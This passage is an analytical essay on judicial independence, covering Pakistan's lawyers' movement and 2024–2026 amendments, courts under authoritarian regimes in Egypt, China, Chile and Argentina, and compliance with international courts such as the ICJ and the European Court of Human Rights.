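Better evidence came in November 2007. The Court had let the presidential election go ahead in October but had forbidden officials to announce the result until it decided whether Musharraf was eligible. On November 3, before it could rule, he declared an emergency, suspended the constitution and required judges to take a new oath. Chaudhry and six colleagues ordered officials and army commanders not to act on the emergency, and judges not to take the oath. The commanders ignored the order, but 64 of the 95 senior judges refused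 the oath. Most judges had taken a similar one under Musharraf in 2000. Minallah says the judges knew by 2007 that the public would see them as villains if they gave in.

If judges cared only about keeping their posts, most would have taken the oath Musharraf required. He dismissed all 64 who refused and put them under house arrest, and a new Supreme Court promptly approved the emergency.

### Who brought the judges back?

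The lawyers could not reverse the dismissals. The police had arrested many of them, and those still free began to boycott the courts. But many lawyers lived on daily fees, so the leaders soon cut the boycott to one full day a week and an hour on each of the other days.

Musharraf's position weakened for other reasons. He gave up command of the army in late November, and his allies lost the election of February 2008. Asif Ali Zardari's Pakistan Peoples Party (PPP) formed a coalition with the party of Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister Musharraf had overthrown. The new government freed the judges and promised to restore them, then stalled. Zardari had reason to be wary of Chaudhry, who had suspended a decree that shielded PPP leaders from corruption cases.

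In June lawyers and dismissed judges led a "long march" to Islamabad. Huge crowds joined them, but Ahsan sent everyone home instead of starting the sit-in that younger lawyers expected. The leaders quarrelled over his decision. Musharraf resigned in August to avoid impeachment. The lawyers had helped make him unpopular, but elected politicians forced him out, and the army under its new chief, Ashfaq Kayani, did not intervene to save him.

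After Zardari became president, he offered judges their posts back if they took a fresh oath. The offers divided the judges far more effectively than house arrest had. By the end of 2008 only 11 were still holding out, and most of them had received no offer.

Then the governing parties quarrelled. In February 2009 the Supreme Court barred Sharif from holding office, and Zardari suspended the Punjab government, which Sharif's party led. When the lawyers set out on a second long march the next month, Sharif and his supporters joined it, and police in Lahore failed to hold them back. Before the marchers reached Islamabad, the government announced that it would restore Chaudhry and the other judges.

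Some of Khan's interviewees thought Sharif had merely supplied the final push, while others thought the movement was fading and needed his crowds. The second view seems more likely, since only 11 judges were left and the leaders were divided. But Sharif could take up the cause only because the lawyers had kept it alive for two years.

The army's part is harder to establish. Many Pakistani lawyers believe Kayani helped negotiate the settlement, and he evidently did not want to use soldiers against the marchers. Protest succeeded in 2009 when the army held back, but the lawyers had lost in November 2007, when the government used force.

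### What the restored court did

The restored Supreme Court quickly removed about a hundred judges who owed their posts to the emergency. In 2012 it ordered the prime minister, Yousaf Raza Gilani, to ask Switzerland to reopen a corruption case against Zardari. Gilani refused, arguing that a president had immunity. The Court convicted him of contempt in April and ruled in June that he could no longer hold office. Its judges included some who had been unable to prevent their own detention in 2007, but Gilani left without any use of force and his party chose a replacement.

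Critics called this overreach. Jaffrelot (2013), in *Rule of Gavel*, wrote that Pakistan had "a government of judges by default" because neither soldiers nor politicians governed credibly. Khan argues more harshly that the movement strengthened a court that had long undermined elected governments. The judges could answer that Gilani had openly defied an order, and that ignoring this would have encouraged others to do the same. But they had chosen to confront a sitting president, and in 2017 the Court also disqualified Sharif, whose supporters had helped to restore it.

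### The amendments nobody stopped

Parliament reduced the Supreme Court's power in two steps. The 26th Amendment, in October 2024, let a parliamentary committee choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges and stopped the Court from acting on its own initiative. The 27th, in November 2025, moved constitutional cases to a new Federal Constitutional Court, and the government selected its first judges. Minallah and another justice resigned in protest.

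The government has a case for the new constitutional court, an idea that goes back to a charter the PPP and Sharif's party signed in 2006. In *Law minister defends creation of FCC* (Malik, 2026), the law minister, Azam Nazeer Tarar, accuses the old Supreme Court of misusing its powers and asks whether judges should be setting food prices. A leader of the bar adds that the new court decided 8,700 cases in its first year. That caseload is a reason to relieve an overloaded court, but not to let the government choose the judges who will review its own acts.

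The circumstances differed from those of 2007 in almost every respect that had helped the lawyers:

| | 2007–2009 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | A general dismissed judges by decree | Parliament amended the constitution |
| Judges' response | 64 of 95 refused a new oath | Two Supreme Court justices resigned over the 27th Amendment |
| Main parties | All eventually backed restoring the judges | Governing parties passed the amendments; the main opposition leader was in prison |
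| National bar election | Musharraf's opponent won with 85% (2007) | The pro-government candidate won by 644 to 400 (2026) |

An amendment is also harder to show on television. Anyone could understand footage of police officers manhandling a chief justice, but few viewers can tell at a glance what is wrong with a new appointments committee.

Minallah puts most weight on television, but he also points out that most parties now seem to have accepted those in power. The PPP's behaviour supports this second point. It helped to write both amendments and asked the Supreme Court to take parliamentary seats from Imran Khan's party, the main opposition, and share them among other parties, including itself. Weingast worried about this situation, in which one group profits from an abuse of another and so has little reason to resist. The Supreme Court had also removed a prime minister from each of the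 two largest governing parties, so they were unlikely to be keen to defend it.

The bar had changed too. The Independent Group, which dominates the national bar bodies, supports the amendments, and one of its leaders is the law minister. The prime minister congratulated him by name after the October 2026 election, according to Radio Pakistan's *PM felicitates Independent Group on SCBA elections victory* (2026). The government's allies now largely controlled the network that Muneer Malik had used to organise a strike overnight. But the losing side still won well over a third of the votes cast for the two candidates, according to Dunya News' *Syed Amjad Shah wins Supreme Court Bar Association presidency* (2026).

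Opponents tried to organise in July 2026, when a committee of lawyers announced a national movement under Ali Ahmed Kurd, who was also a leader in 2007. It was to begin in Peshawar after the summer break. *Lawyers announce drive for rule of law* (Malik, 2026) reports that about two dozen bar officials attended the committee's meeting. In 2007 more than a hundred association presidents had agreed to strike within hours.

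By late 2026 the new constitutional court was firmly in place, but its standing was disputed. In August the Supreme Court refused even to accept a petition against the 27th Amendment, according to Express News (2026). On November 25 the Pakistan Bar Council, which had called the first strike in 2007, held a ceremony for the constitutional court's anniversary, and only two Supreme Court justices attended.

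The strongest challenge came from inside the governing alliance. In November the PPP's chairman, Bilawal Bhutto-Zardari, said that a "brute majority" had passed the 27th Amendment and asked whether a court could work if only the government trusted it. *Bilawal's speech raises more questions about FCC* (Malik, 2026) quotes a bar leader who compared the party's earlier strategy to feeding a crocodile in the hope of being eaten last. Insurance theory would predict this change once a party starts to fear that it will be the next target, but it came a year after the PPP's votes could have stopped the amendment.

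### Israel in 2023

Israelis protested before their government had weakened the courts. In January 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu's government proposed to take control of judicial appointments and let a bare majority of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, override the Supreme Court. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated every week, and military reservists threatened to stop volunteering for duty. In March Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister for urging a pause. Crowds filled the streets that night, unions called a general strike and departing flights stopped. Netanyahu postponed the plan the next day.

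The protesters had more leverage than Pakistan's lawyers because they included people whom the army and the economy needed. They still could not stop the government from proceeding in smaller steps. In July the Knesset passed one part of the plan, a law that barred judges from overturning government decisions for being extremely unreasonable. On January 1, 2024, the Supreme Court struck down the law by 8 to 7, and 12 of the 15 justices held that the court could review even the Basic Laws, which serve as Israel's constitution.

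Ministers condemned the ruling but had little opportunity to defy it. As with section 13 in *Marbury*, the case concerned the judges' own powers, so the decision took effect without anyone else having to act. Israel was also at war by then, and the government had little desire for another domestic crisis. In March 2025, with the war ongoing, the Knesset nevertheless gave politicians more say in choosing judges, starting after the next election.

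## Why do authoritarian rulers keep courts, and when are they bound by them?

Pervez Musharraf commanded Pakistan's army and didn't need judges to enforce his 2007 emergency, but he evidently wanted a court's approval. Other dictators have kept courts that ruled against them, sometimes for decades.

### What a dictator gets from judges

*The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics* (Ginsburg and Moustafa, 2008) identifies five uses that authoritarian rulers have for courts. A ruler can use courts to punish opponents, to claim that the regime is lawful, to find out what lower officials are doing, and to reassure investors that the state won't take their property. A ruler can also leave an unpopular decision to judges and let them take the blame.

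Most of these uses require judges with some independence. People won't report a corrupt official to a judge whom the official controls. They won't blame judges for ending a popular subsidy if they think the president dictated the ruling. A court that never rules against the government does little to make the government look lawful. Punishing opponents takes the least independence, since the judges at Stalin's show trials had none.

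The argument is clearest for property. Suppose an investor can build a factory for 100 and get back 130, unless the state seizes it. The investment is worthwhile only if the chance of seizure is below about 23%. A ruler's promise not to seize the factory doesn't lower that chance much, because seizure becomes tempting once the factory exists. A court can lower it if the judges would rule against a seizure and ignoring their ruling would scare off other investors.

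Ginsburg and Moustafa think secure dictators are the most likely to give judges power, because they can wait years for the benefits. A ruler who may soon fall has more reason to seize property now. Insurance theory, in which politicians protect courts because they expect to lose office, therefore doesn't fit authoritarian regimes well.

An independent court is also a risk to the ruler, because opponents can use it to bring cases, publicise abuses and sometimes win. Ginsburg and Moustafa describe several ways rulers limit this risk without attacking judges. Francisco Franco left Spain's ordinary judges fairly independent but sent political cases to special tribunals. Other rulers restrict who can sue and over what, or harass the lawyers and campaigners who would bring cases.

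### Egypt's court for investors

Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised much of Egypt's economy in the 1950s and 1960s. His successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted private investment back, but investors had little reason to trust the state that had taken their predecessors' companies. Moustafa (2003) argues in *Law versus the State* that the regime created the Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979, and made it unusually independent, mainly to reassure these investors.

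The Court was also useful to Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak. In dozens of rulings it overturned socialist policies he wanted to abandon, and the government could say it was merely respecting the law.

Opposition parties, lawyers' associations and human rights groups soon began to use the Court too. It struck down one election law in the 1980s and another in 1990, after which Mubarak dissolved parliament and held new elections. In 2000 it required judges to supervise every election in full, a decision that MERIP's *Dissidence and Deference Among Egyptian Judges* (2016) calls "momentous". But the judges had no control outside the polling stations, where police turned many opposition voters away. Even so, the ruling party's official candidates won fewer than half the seats that year. The party kept its large majority only because many winning independents joined it.

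The Court was much more careful about the regime's main tools of repression. According to Ginsburg and Moustafa, it never ruled on challenges to the emergency laws or to military trials of civilians. They think this restraint helped the Court survive. Mubarak could tolerate rulings against him on elections more easily while he could still have his opponents tried in military courts.

Mubarak lost patience with the Court after the 2000 election. In 2001 he appointed a loyal justice ministry official, Fathi Naguib, as chief justice, breaking a convention of promoting the Court's most senior judge. Naguib then brought in several new judges. Elected governments in Hungary and Poland later captured their courts in a similar way. In 2007 Mubarak's party amended the constitution to end the requirement for a judge at every ballot box.

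This is roughly what we would expect if investors had been the Court's only protection. Investors needed judges who would protect property, and a court can do that without interfering in elections.

### Suing officials in China

China's leaders have tried to keep these two kinds of independence apart from the start. Since 1990 the Administrative Litigation Law has let citizens sue government bodies over decisions that affect them. Ginsburg and Moustafa report that the Communist Party turned to such lawsuits as ideology and orders from above became less effective at controlling local officials. A central government can't easily see what thousands of county offices are doing, and local officials have little reason to report their own abuses, but the people they mistreat know what happened and have a motive to report it.

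The law covers personal and property rights but doesn't mention freedom of speech, association or assembly. A farmer can use it to challenge an official who takes a field, but a banned political group can't use it to challenge the ban. Mexico's ruling party took a similar approach during its seven decades in power, letting citizens challenge how an official had applied a policy to them without threatening the policy itself. Even if citizens won most of their cases under such a law, their wins would show that judges constrained local officials, not the party that appointed those officials.

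Wang, in *Tying the Autocrat's Hands* (2015), explains why Chinese courts are fairer in commercial cases than political ones. Wang argues that rulers respect the law when they need the cooperation of organised groups that own valuable, movable assets but lack political connections. A well-connected local company can phone an official instead of going to court, and a landowner without connections can't take the land elsewhere. Foreign investors lack connections but can leave, so the government has to offer them fair judges.

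Wang finds that the rule of law is stronger in regions with many foreign investors, as the theory predicts. But investors may also prefer places that already have good courts, and richer regions can afford better judges. The theory also suggests that this protection is fragile, because the government would have less reason to keep its judges fair if foreign investors left for other reasons or gained connections in the local party.

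Since 2014, China's central government has been moving control of local courts' budgets and appointments from cities and counties to the provinces. This makes it harder for a mayor to pressure a judge, but the judge still answers to the Communist Party.

### A junta bound by its own constitution

In Chile, judges constrained the dictatorship in deciding who would rule the country. The commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police took power in 1973 and governed as a junta, with the army's commander, Augusto Pinochet, as president. Their 1980 constitution gave Pinochet eight more years, followed by a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should have another eight. It also created a seven-member Constitutional Tribunal that had to approve the most important laws before they took effect. The regime controlled all appointments and expected the judges to approve whatever it sent them.

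In September 1985 the Tribunal reviewed a law setting up an Electoral Court, the only body that could have supervised the plebiscite. The junta planned for the Electoral Court to begin work only after the vote, and one provision of the constitution seemed to allow this. The judges ruled that the constitution's broader principles required a legitimate vote, and that a vote without an electoral court could not be legitimate.

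Verdugo (2021), in *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It*, describes the rulings that followed. In 1986 the Tribunal struck down 12 provisions of a law on voter registration, leaving officials less freedom to cancel registrations. In 1987 the Tribunal made it easier for opponents to form and fund parties. In 1988 it made the junta set a precise date for the plebiscite, which helped the opposition plan its campaign.

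The junta obeyed, and the Electoral Court supervised the vote on October 5, 1988, in which about 56% of voters rejected Pinochet. *Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, 1988) shows that the court was still holding two sessions a day a month later. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990.

Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) that dictators can bind themselves when several of them share power, contrary to the usual assumption that they can't because whoever makes the rules can change them. Transcripts of the secret meetings of Chile's junta show that its commanders adopted rules soon after the coup to protect themselves from each other, and that the junta could legislate only if all of them agreed. Pinochet therefore couldn't change the rules on his own when the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against him.

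Verdugo thinks Barros goes too far in comparing this with constitutional government, but agrees that divisions within the regime were crucial. Many of its supporters took the promised return to civilian rule seriously. Two of the commanders wanted a civilian candidate, or at least wanted Pinochet to leave the army before standing. The judges had based their rulings on the regime's own constitution, so ignoring them would have discredited the document that held Pinochet's coalition together. The constitution also protected the armed forces' influence after a transition.

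Pinochet also expected to win. An opposition poll in June 1988 put him behind by 41% to 37%, but he preferred official polls that showed him ahead, so obeying the Tribunal seemed less risky than it was. These explanations are hard to separate, because if he had expected to lose, he might have tried to defy the judges and been stopped by the other commanders. On the night of the plebiscite, before the government admitted that Pinochet had lost, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that he had. This suggests that Pinochet would have had trouble defying the result.

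The regime did punish one judge. Eugenio Valenzuela had written the 1985 ruling, and the regime did not reappoint him when his term ended.

### Judges who desert a falling government

Argentina's judges had much less protection. The constitution gave Supreme Court justices life tenure, but they lasted an average of 5.6 years because new governments kept replacing them. Helmke (2002), in *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, argues that such judges obey the government only while it looks secure. Once it seems likely to fall, they have more to fear from its successor and start ruling against the government that appointed them.

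Suppose a judge would lose 6 points by ruling against a government that survives, and 4 by ruling for one that falls. If the government has a 60% chance of surviving, the judge loses 3.6 points on average by ruling against it and 1.6 by ruling for it, so the judge rules for it. At 20%, the average losses are 1.2 and 3.2, so the judge rules against it. The judge switches sides when the government's chance of survival drops below 40%.

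Helmke tested this with 7,562 votes by individual justices between 1976 and 1995, in cases that named the state as a party or concerned a decree by the current government. Both the military government and Raúl Alfonsín's elected government that followed it were collapsing in their last two years. Carlos Menem was popular and heading for re-election, so his judges had no reason to turn against him.

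| Government | All votes against it, earlier | All votes against it, last two years | Decree cases, year before | Decree cases, last two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military, 1976–83 | 36% (to 1980) | 48%, then 46% | 24% | 48%, then 51% |
| Alfonsín, 1983–89 | 37% | 47% | 25% | 35%, then 67% |
| Menem's first term, 1989–95 | 40% (1993) | About 25% | 37% | 30%, then 25% |

New appointments don't explain the change under the military government, because four justices who served both before and during its last two years also became much more likely to vote against it. The results also don't depend on the types of case that reached the Court, as far as Helmke could measure them.

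The evidence on the most sensitive cases is more mixed. None of the 11 votes in habeas corpus cases went against the military in 1981, but 69% of the 39 votes did in 1982. Because the court had five justices, those 39 votes represent only about eight cases. In decree cases, 58% of votes went against Alfonsín's government in 1986, before it was in serious trouble. In cases that the government had appealed, Alfonsín's judges did not become more hostile at the end.

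Judges may also have wanted to rule against the government all along and felt safe doing so only when it weakened. This seems less likely for the military's judges, because the generals had chosen them. If those judges were trying to save their jobs, they failed, since Alfonsín replaced the whole Court in 1983, but three of Alfonsín's own judges kept their seats under Menem.

Judges who defect in this way can hasten a government's fall but offer little protection before then. Helmke warns that they are following the next ruler's wishes rather than the law.

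### Do these courts mainly help the dictator?

In these four countries, judges constrained rulers when the government gained something from judicial independence (Egypt and China), when commanders shared power (Chile), or when the government was about to lose power (Argentina). Sceptics can accept this and still argue that courts do dictators more good than harm, because a dictator gains investment, information and respectability from them and can stop the judges whenever they become dangerous.

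Judges often know how little they can do against a government that rules by force. After Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines in 1972, two Supreme Court justices wrote that only a stronger force could challenge such a government. Ginsburg and Moustafa point out that the more a court defers to a dictator, the more independence he is likely to allow it. An authoritarian court's formal independence may therefore mean that it is obedient.

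Evidence from Chile's ordinary courts supports the sceptics. The junta kept the Supreme Court's judges and had no need to replace them, because they and the lower courts rejected most of the thousands of habeas corpus petitions filed for people the regime had detained. Hilbink (2007), in *Judges beyond Politics in Democracy and Dictatorship*, asks why judges whom democratic governments had trained and appointed supported Pinochet so strongly. Part of Hilbink's answer, as Ginsburg and Moustafa summarise it, is that the Supreme Court controlled promotions and disciplined judges who stepped out of line.

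China fits the sceptical view best, because its leaders gain from lawsuits against local officials and have excluded from these lawsuits the political rights that would threaten them. In Egypt, the same view explains the Court's economic rulings but not its election cases. Mubarak would have had little reason to take over the Court in 2001 if it had only been helping him.

The same Constitutional Tribunal rulings that helped Chile's regime also let Chileans remove Pinochet from the presidency without a war. Because the commanders obeyed the rulings, their constitution outlasted their rule, and the regime kept much of what it wanted, including unelected senators and limits on removing military chiefs. Barros quotes Pinochet telling Chileans the day after his defeat that only the choice of president had been in question, not the constitution.

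Even a compliant court can limit violence. Ginsburg and Moustafa cite research by Anthony Pereira comparing the military regimes of Brazil, Chile and Argentina. Brazil's generals, and to a lesser extent Chile's, trusted judges enough to prosecute many opponents. Argentina's courts kept more independence, but the military bypassed them and killed far more people without trial. The regimes differed in other ways too, so judicial independence was probably not the main cause of this difference, but a dictator who can't rely on the judges may stop using them.

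## Why do states obey international courts that have no means of enforcement?

Pinochet obeyed Chile's judges partly because he could not count on the other commanders' support if he refused. International judges rarely have such powerful allies inside the government they rule against, and no higher government can make the losing state obey. Jeffrey Staton and Will Moore argue that domestic and international courts face similar problems in constraining governments. This seems right, but national judges work among the officials and voters whose help they need, while international judges have to find help elsewhere. How much help they get varies greatly from court to court.

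### A court with a veto behind it

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, either for one dispute or in advance. If the loser ignores a judgment, the winner can ask the UN Security Council to enforce it. According to *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025), the Council has never enforced a judgment. Any of its five permanent members can veto an attempt.

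In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming the Contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, and stopped taking part after losing that argument. In June 1986 the Court held that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance. Eleven of the 15 members voted in favour, but the United States vetoed the resolution. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after voters had elected a government friendlier to Washington.

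Such open refusals are rare. Garay and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Constanze Schulte, which found only four cases in which a state had openly and wilfully disregarded a final judgment. Colter Paulson counted only full compliance and found it in about 80% of cases from 1946 to 1987 and 60% from 1987 to 2004. The measured rate can also depend on when a researcher checks. In 1949 the Court ordered Albania to compensate Britain for warships damaged by mines. Albania refused for four decades, then agreed in 1992 to pay a smaller sum.

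States obey the provisional measures of the International Court of Justice, its binding orders while a case is under way, only about half the time. But they have always obeyed orders to file a report on their compliance, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. In 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, from genocide. Myanmar filed twelve reports while its forces continued to attack Rohingya. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) explains that the Court kept such reports secret until it changed its rules in December 2025. Publishing them makes evasion easier to notice, but voters can do little to punish Myanmar's generals for it.

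On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice held by 9 votes to 6 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. It ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and restore their property or compensate them. Myanmar has two years to report on restitution and compensation. Within a week of the ruling, President Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017, said his government would not comply with parts of it, according to Outlook India's *'Inappropriate' ICJ Orders?* (2026).

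Britain and France asked the Security Council to meet, and Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026) expected the meeting on December 7. China and Russia can veto any enforcement, and both vetoed a resolution on Myanmar in 2007.

Compliance estimates may have fallen because the Court now hears more cases and harder ones, not necessarily because states have become less law-abiding. The Court handled one or two cases a year in the 1970s and now has 20 to 30, including several about wars that are still going on. As Downs and colleagues argued about treaties, perfect compliance may mean only that states were asked to do little.

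### Paying without changing the law

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from individuals against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A state that loses may have to pay compensation, put right what it did to the applicant, and change its law or practice so that the violation doesn't happen again. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises these measures and closes the case when it is satisfied with what the state has done.

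The Committee calls a case "leading" if it reveals a new problem that may need a general reform, and "repetitive" if it concerns a problem the Committee is already supervising. It can close a repetitive case once the applicant has received redress, even if the law that caused the violation is still in force. The table uses figures from the Council of Europe's *19th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers* (2026) and excludes cases against Russia.

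| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive cases closed | 733 | 755 |
| Leading cases closed | 161 | 194 |
| Leading cases pending at the end of the year | 1,149 | 1,162 |
| Leading cases pending for more than five years | 519 | 526 |
| Payments made on time | 711 | 599 |
| Payments made late | 289 | 232 |

States paid on time in 72% of the cases in which they paid in 2025, but 45% of the leading cases still pending had been open for more than five years. Hungary, for example, was compensating people faster than it was removing the causes of their complaints. It made 78 payments on time and only four late, but 92 of the 98 Hungarian cases that the Committee closed were repetitive.

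None of these figures is a simple compliance rate. A pending case may involve a government that is slowly building better prisons or one that doesn't intend to change anything. A case can also be closed after a state has done very little. In 2005 the court held that Britain's blanket ban on prisoners voting violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Members of Parliament voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The government eventually offered to let some prisoners vote while on temporary release, which it expected to affect about 100 people, and the Committee closed the case in 2018. Its members may have been reluctant to press Britain too hard because most of their own governments had unfinished cases.

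The Committee has little to threaten a determined government with. In 2019 the court told Türkiye to release Osman Kavala, a philanthropist the government had detained to silence him. The Committee discussed the case at every one of its human rights meetings in 2025, and he was still in prison at the end of the year.

### Fines and arrests

The EU's Court of Justice can fine states. In July 2021 it ordered Poland to suspend a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. Poland didn't comply, and in October the court fined it €1 million a day. When Poland refused to pay, the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022 but kept other rules the court objected to, and the court halved the fine in April 2023. By the time the fine stopped that June, Poland had lost more than €500 million.

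The EU was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money until Poland changed its treatment of judges. At €1 million a day, the fine would have taken almost a century to reach that amount. Poland's partial retreat is therefore better evidence that states obey when they depend on EU money than that they obey because of fines. The Commission released the funds in 2024, after a new government had promised reforms but before it had passed most of them.

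The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, but it has no police and needs states to arrest suspects. By 2025 its judges had publicly issued about 60 arrest warrants, and a little over 20 suspects had ended up in custody. Mongolia, a member of the court, welcomed Vladimir Putin in September 2024 despite a warrant for his arrest. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had fallen out bitterly with Duterte's family, so obeying the court also removed a rival.

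### Why a loser might give way

Even without any threat of punishment, a ruling can change what the losing state does. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams argue in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004) that a ruling can serve as a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to act on it.

Suppose two states, A and B, claim the same border area, and each can insist on its claim or give way. The table shows made-up numbers for what each state gains or loses, with A's result first.

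| | B insists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −6, −6 | 4, 0 |
| **A gives way** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If both insist, they fight, which is the worst outcome for both. Suppose B thinks there is an 80% chance that A will give way. B gains 2 on average by insisting and 1.6 by giving way, so it insists. If A thinks the same about B, it insists too, and they go to war. Suppose instead that a court awards the area to A, and B's estimate that A will give way falls to 20%. B would then lose 4 on average by insisting and gain 0.4 by giving way, so it gives way. B does this because it believes the ruling has made A more determined, whether or not it respects the court.

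This fits some border disputes well. Libya and Chad had fought over the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of desert along their border, before they took the dispute to the ICJ. The Court awarded it to Chad in February 1994, and Libya withdrew its troops by the end of May. But Libya had already suffered heavy defeats, so it may have wanted a respectable way to end the dispute.

The argument doesn't work if one side would rather fight than lose. The United States had little to fear from a clash with Nicaragua, so the ruling gave it no reason to expect a worse result from continuing. Kavala can't threaten Türkiye with anything either.

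A ruling can also help other states act together against the loser, much as a domestic ruling can help citizens resist a government. Britain expelled Myanmar's military attaché immediately after the genocide ruling, according to the Burmese broadcaster DVB (2026). Garay and colleagues want states to go much further. They argue that a country that disobeys the ICJ wrongs every other country, because all of them depend on a peaceful way to settle disputes. On this view, any state could lawfully take countermeasures, such as suspending trade obligations. This would get around the Security Council veto, but small countries would still hesitate to punish a large one.

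States may also obey because they want others to obey in return. This reason is strongest when a state can respond to the treatment of its citizens abroad by treating the other state's citizens the same way. American police should tell arrested foreigners that they can contact their consulate, partly because Americans arrested abroad want the same help. Human rights treaties offer no such exchange, since Germany won't jail a German philanthropist in response to Turkey's jailing of the Turkish philanthropist Osman Kavala.

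States also obey courts to protect their reputation for keeping promises, because they want other states to sign treaties with them. But the damage to a state's reputation can be limited, because other governments may reasonably conclude that a state that breaks a human rights ruling will still honour a trade agreement.

### When a ruling comes home

International judges get their most dependable help from people inside the losing state. Since *Costa v. ENEL*, national judges have had to set aside national laws that conflict with EU law, so a government that ignores the EU's court may have to defy its own judges too. This helps explain why the Polish government wanted to discipline judges and why the EU's court was so concerned.

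Campaigners and opposition parties can use a ruling even if it was against another country. Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten's *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014) found that when the European Court of Human Rights ruled against one state on gay or transgender rights, other states became more likely to adopt the same reform. The effect was especially strong where public acceptance was low but national courts could use the ruling to strike down laws. We would expect the opposite pattern if the rulings had only followed public opinion.

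American courts helped Mexico much less. In *Avena* (2004), the ICJ held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, most of them on death row, by not promptly telling them they could contact their consulate. It ordered the United States to review their convictions and sentences. An Oklahoma court halted the execution of one of them, Osbaldo Torres, and the governor commuted his sentence.

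President George W. Bush told state courts in February 2005 to carry out the ruling. A week later his administration withdrew from the protocol under which Mexico had sued, although the United States had used it in 1979 to sue Iran over the Tehran hostages. José Medellín had taken part in the murder of two teenage girls, and Texas refused to review his case because he had raised the consular issue too late under the state's rules.

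In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international duty to obey the ICJ's judgment, but held by 6 to 3 that American courts could not enforce it unless Congress passed a law to that effect. The UN Charter says that each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions, which Chief Justice John Roberts read as a promise that the political branches would act. He added that the Charter provides only for enforcement by the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, so its drafters were unlikely to have expected judges to enforce rulings automatically.

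Roberts also held that Bush could not turn the judgment into domestic law on his own, placing his order in the category of Jackson's steel case opinion where presidential power is weakest. A limit on presidential power at home therefore blocked a president who was trying to obey an international court. The ICJ ordered the United States to take all necessary steps to prevent the execution, but Congress didn't act in time, and Texas executed Medellín on August 5, 2008.

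### Do independent judges get less obedience?

In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), Eric Posner and John Yoo argue that international judges can be too independent. They compare permanent courts with temporary panels of arbitrators, whom the two sides choose for one dispute. An arbitrator who wants more work has to find a solution that both governments can accept. Permanent judges don't depend on either side, so they may follow their own ideals or favour other interests, and governments will then ignore them or stop using the court. Posner and Yoo think the EU's Court of Justice is a poor model for other courts because it owes its success to Europe's unusual political and economic unity.

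Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year, in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, that Posner and Yoo had measured both independence and effectiveness badly and had left out several successful courts. They argue that states want independent judges because a state's promise is more believable if it can't control the judges who rule on it. Governments can still restrain these judges by choosing who serves, limiting the court's jurisdiction or criticising its reasoning, an arrangement Helfer and Slaughter call "constrained independence".

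The main problem with comparing compliance rates is the selection effect. Two governments that choose an arbitrator together usually both want to end the dispute. Permanent courts also hear cases against governments that did not want to take part, so we would expect governments to disobey them more often even if their judges were as good as the arbitrators. Posner and Yoo concede that such problems prevent a firm conclusion.

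Later events don't settle the argument either. States have brought far more cases to the ICJ, which suggests the court's independence hasn't deterred them. But Posner and Yoo were also pessimistic about the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and it stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges had overreached.

### Leaving the court, or punishing it

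Russia began resisting the Strasbourg court years before the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. A 2015 law let Russia's Constitutional Court declare Strasbourg rulings unenforceable, and in 2017 the Constitutional Court decided that Russia need not pay €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company. The Strasbourg court can still rule on what Russia did before September 16, 2022, but the Russian government no longer replies to the Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with the court's rulings. At the end of 2025, 3,025 cases against Russia were pending before the Committee, 44% of its total, and Russia owed over €3 billion including interest.

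Azerbaijan has stopped cooperating without leaving the European system, which has no good way to respond when a government stops replying. Azerbaijan last wrote to the Committee in March 2025. The Committee closed 70 Azerbaijani cases in 2024 and seven in 2025, and the number of payments Azerbaijan made on time fell from 25 to one.

In 2025 the United States, which has never joined the International Criminal Court, imposed sanctions on eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors because of investigations of Americans and Israelis. Sanctions can make daily life difficult even for judges living in Europe, because many foreign banks would rather close an account than risk trouble with the American authorities.

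There is some evidence that pressure makes international judges more cautious. *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (Stiansen and Voeten, 2020) found that the Strasbourg court had become more restrained towards established democracies that criticised it. In 2012, after Britain's Parliament had rejected the ruling on prisoners' votes, the court upheld an Italian voting ban that applied only to prisoners serving longer sentences, and gave states wide discretion over which prisoners to exclude. The criticism may have persuaded the judges rather than frightened them. But the court, which has no Russian cooperation left to lose, has continued to rule against Russia, most recently in a case about children taken from childcare institutions in Crimea (2026).

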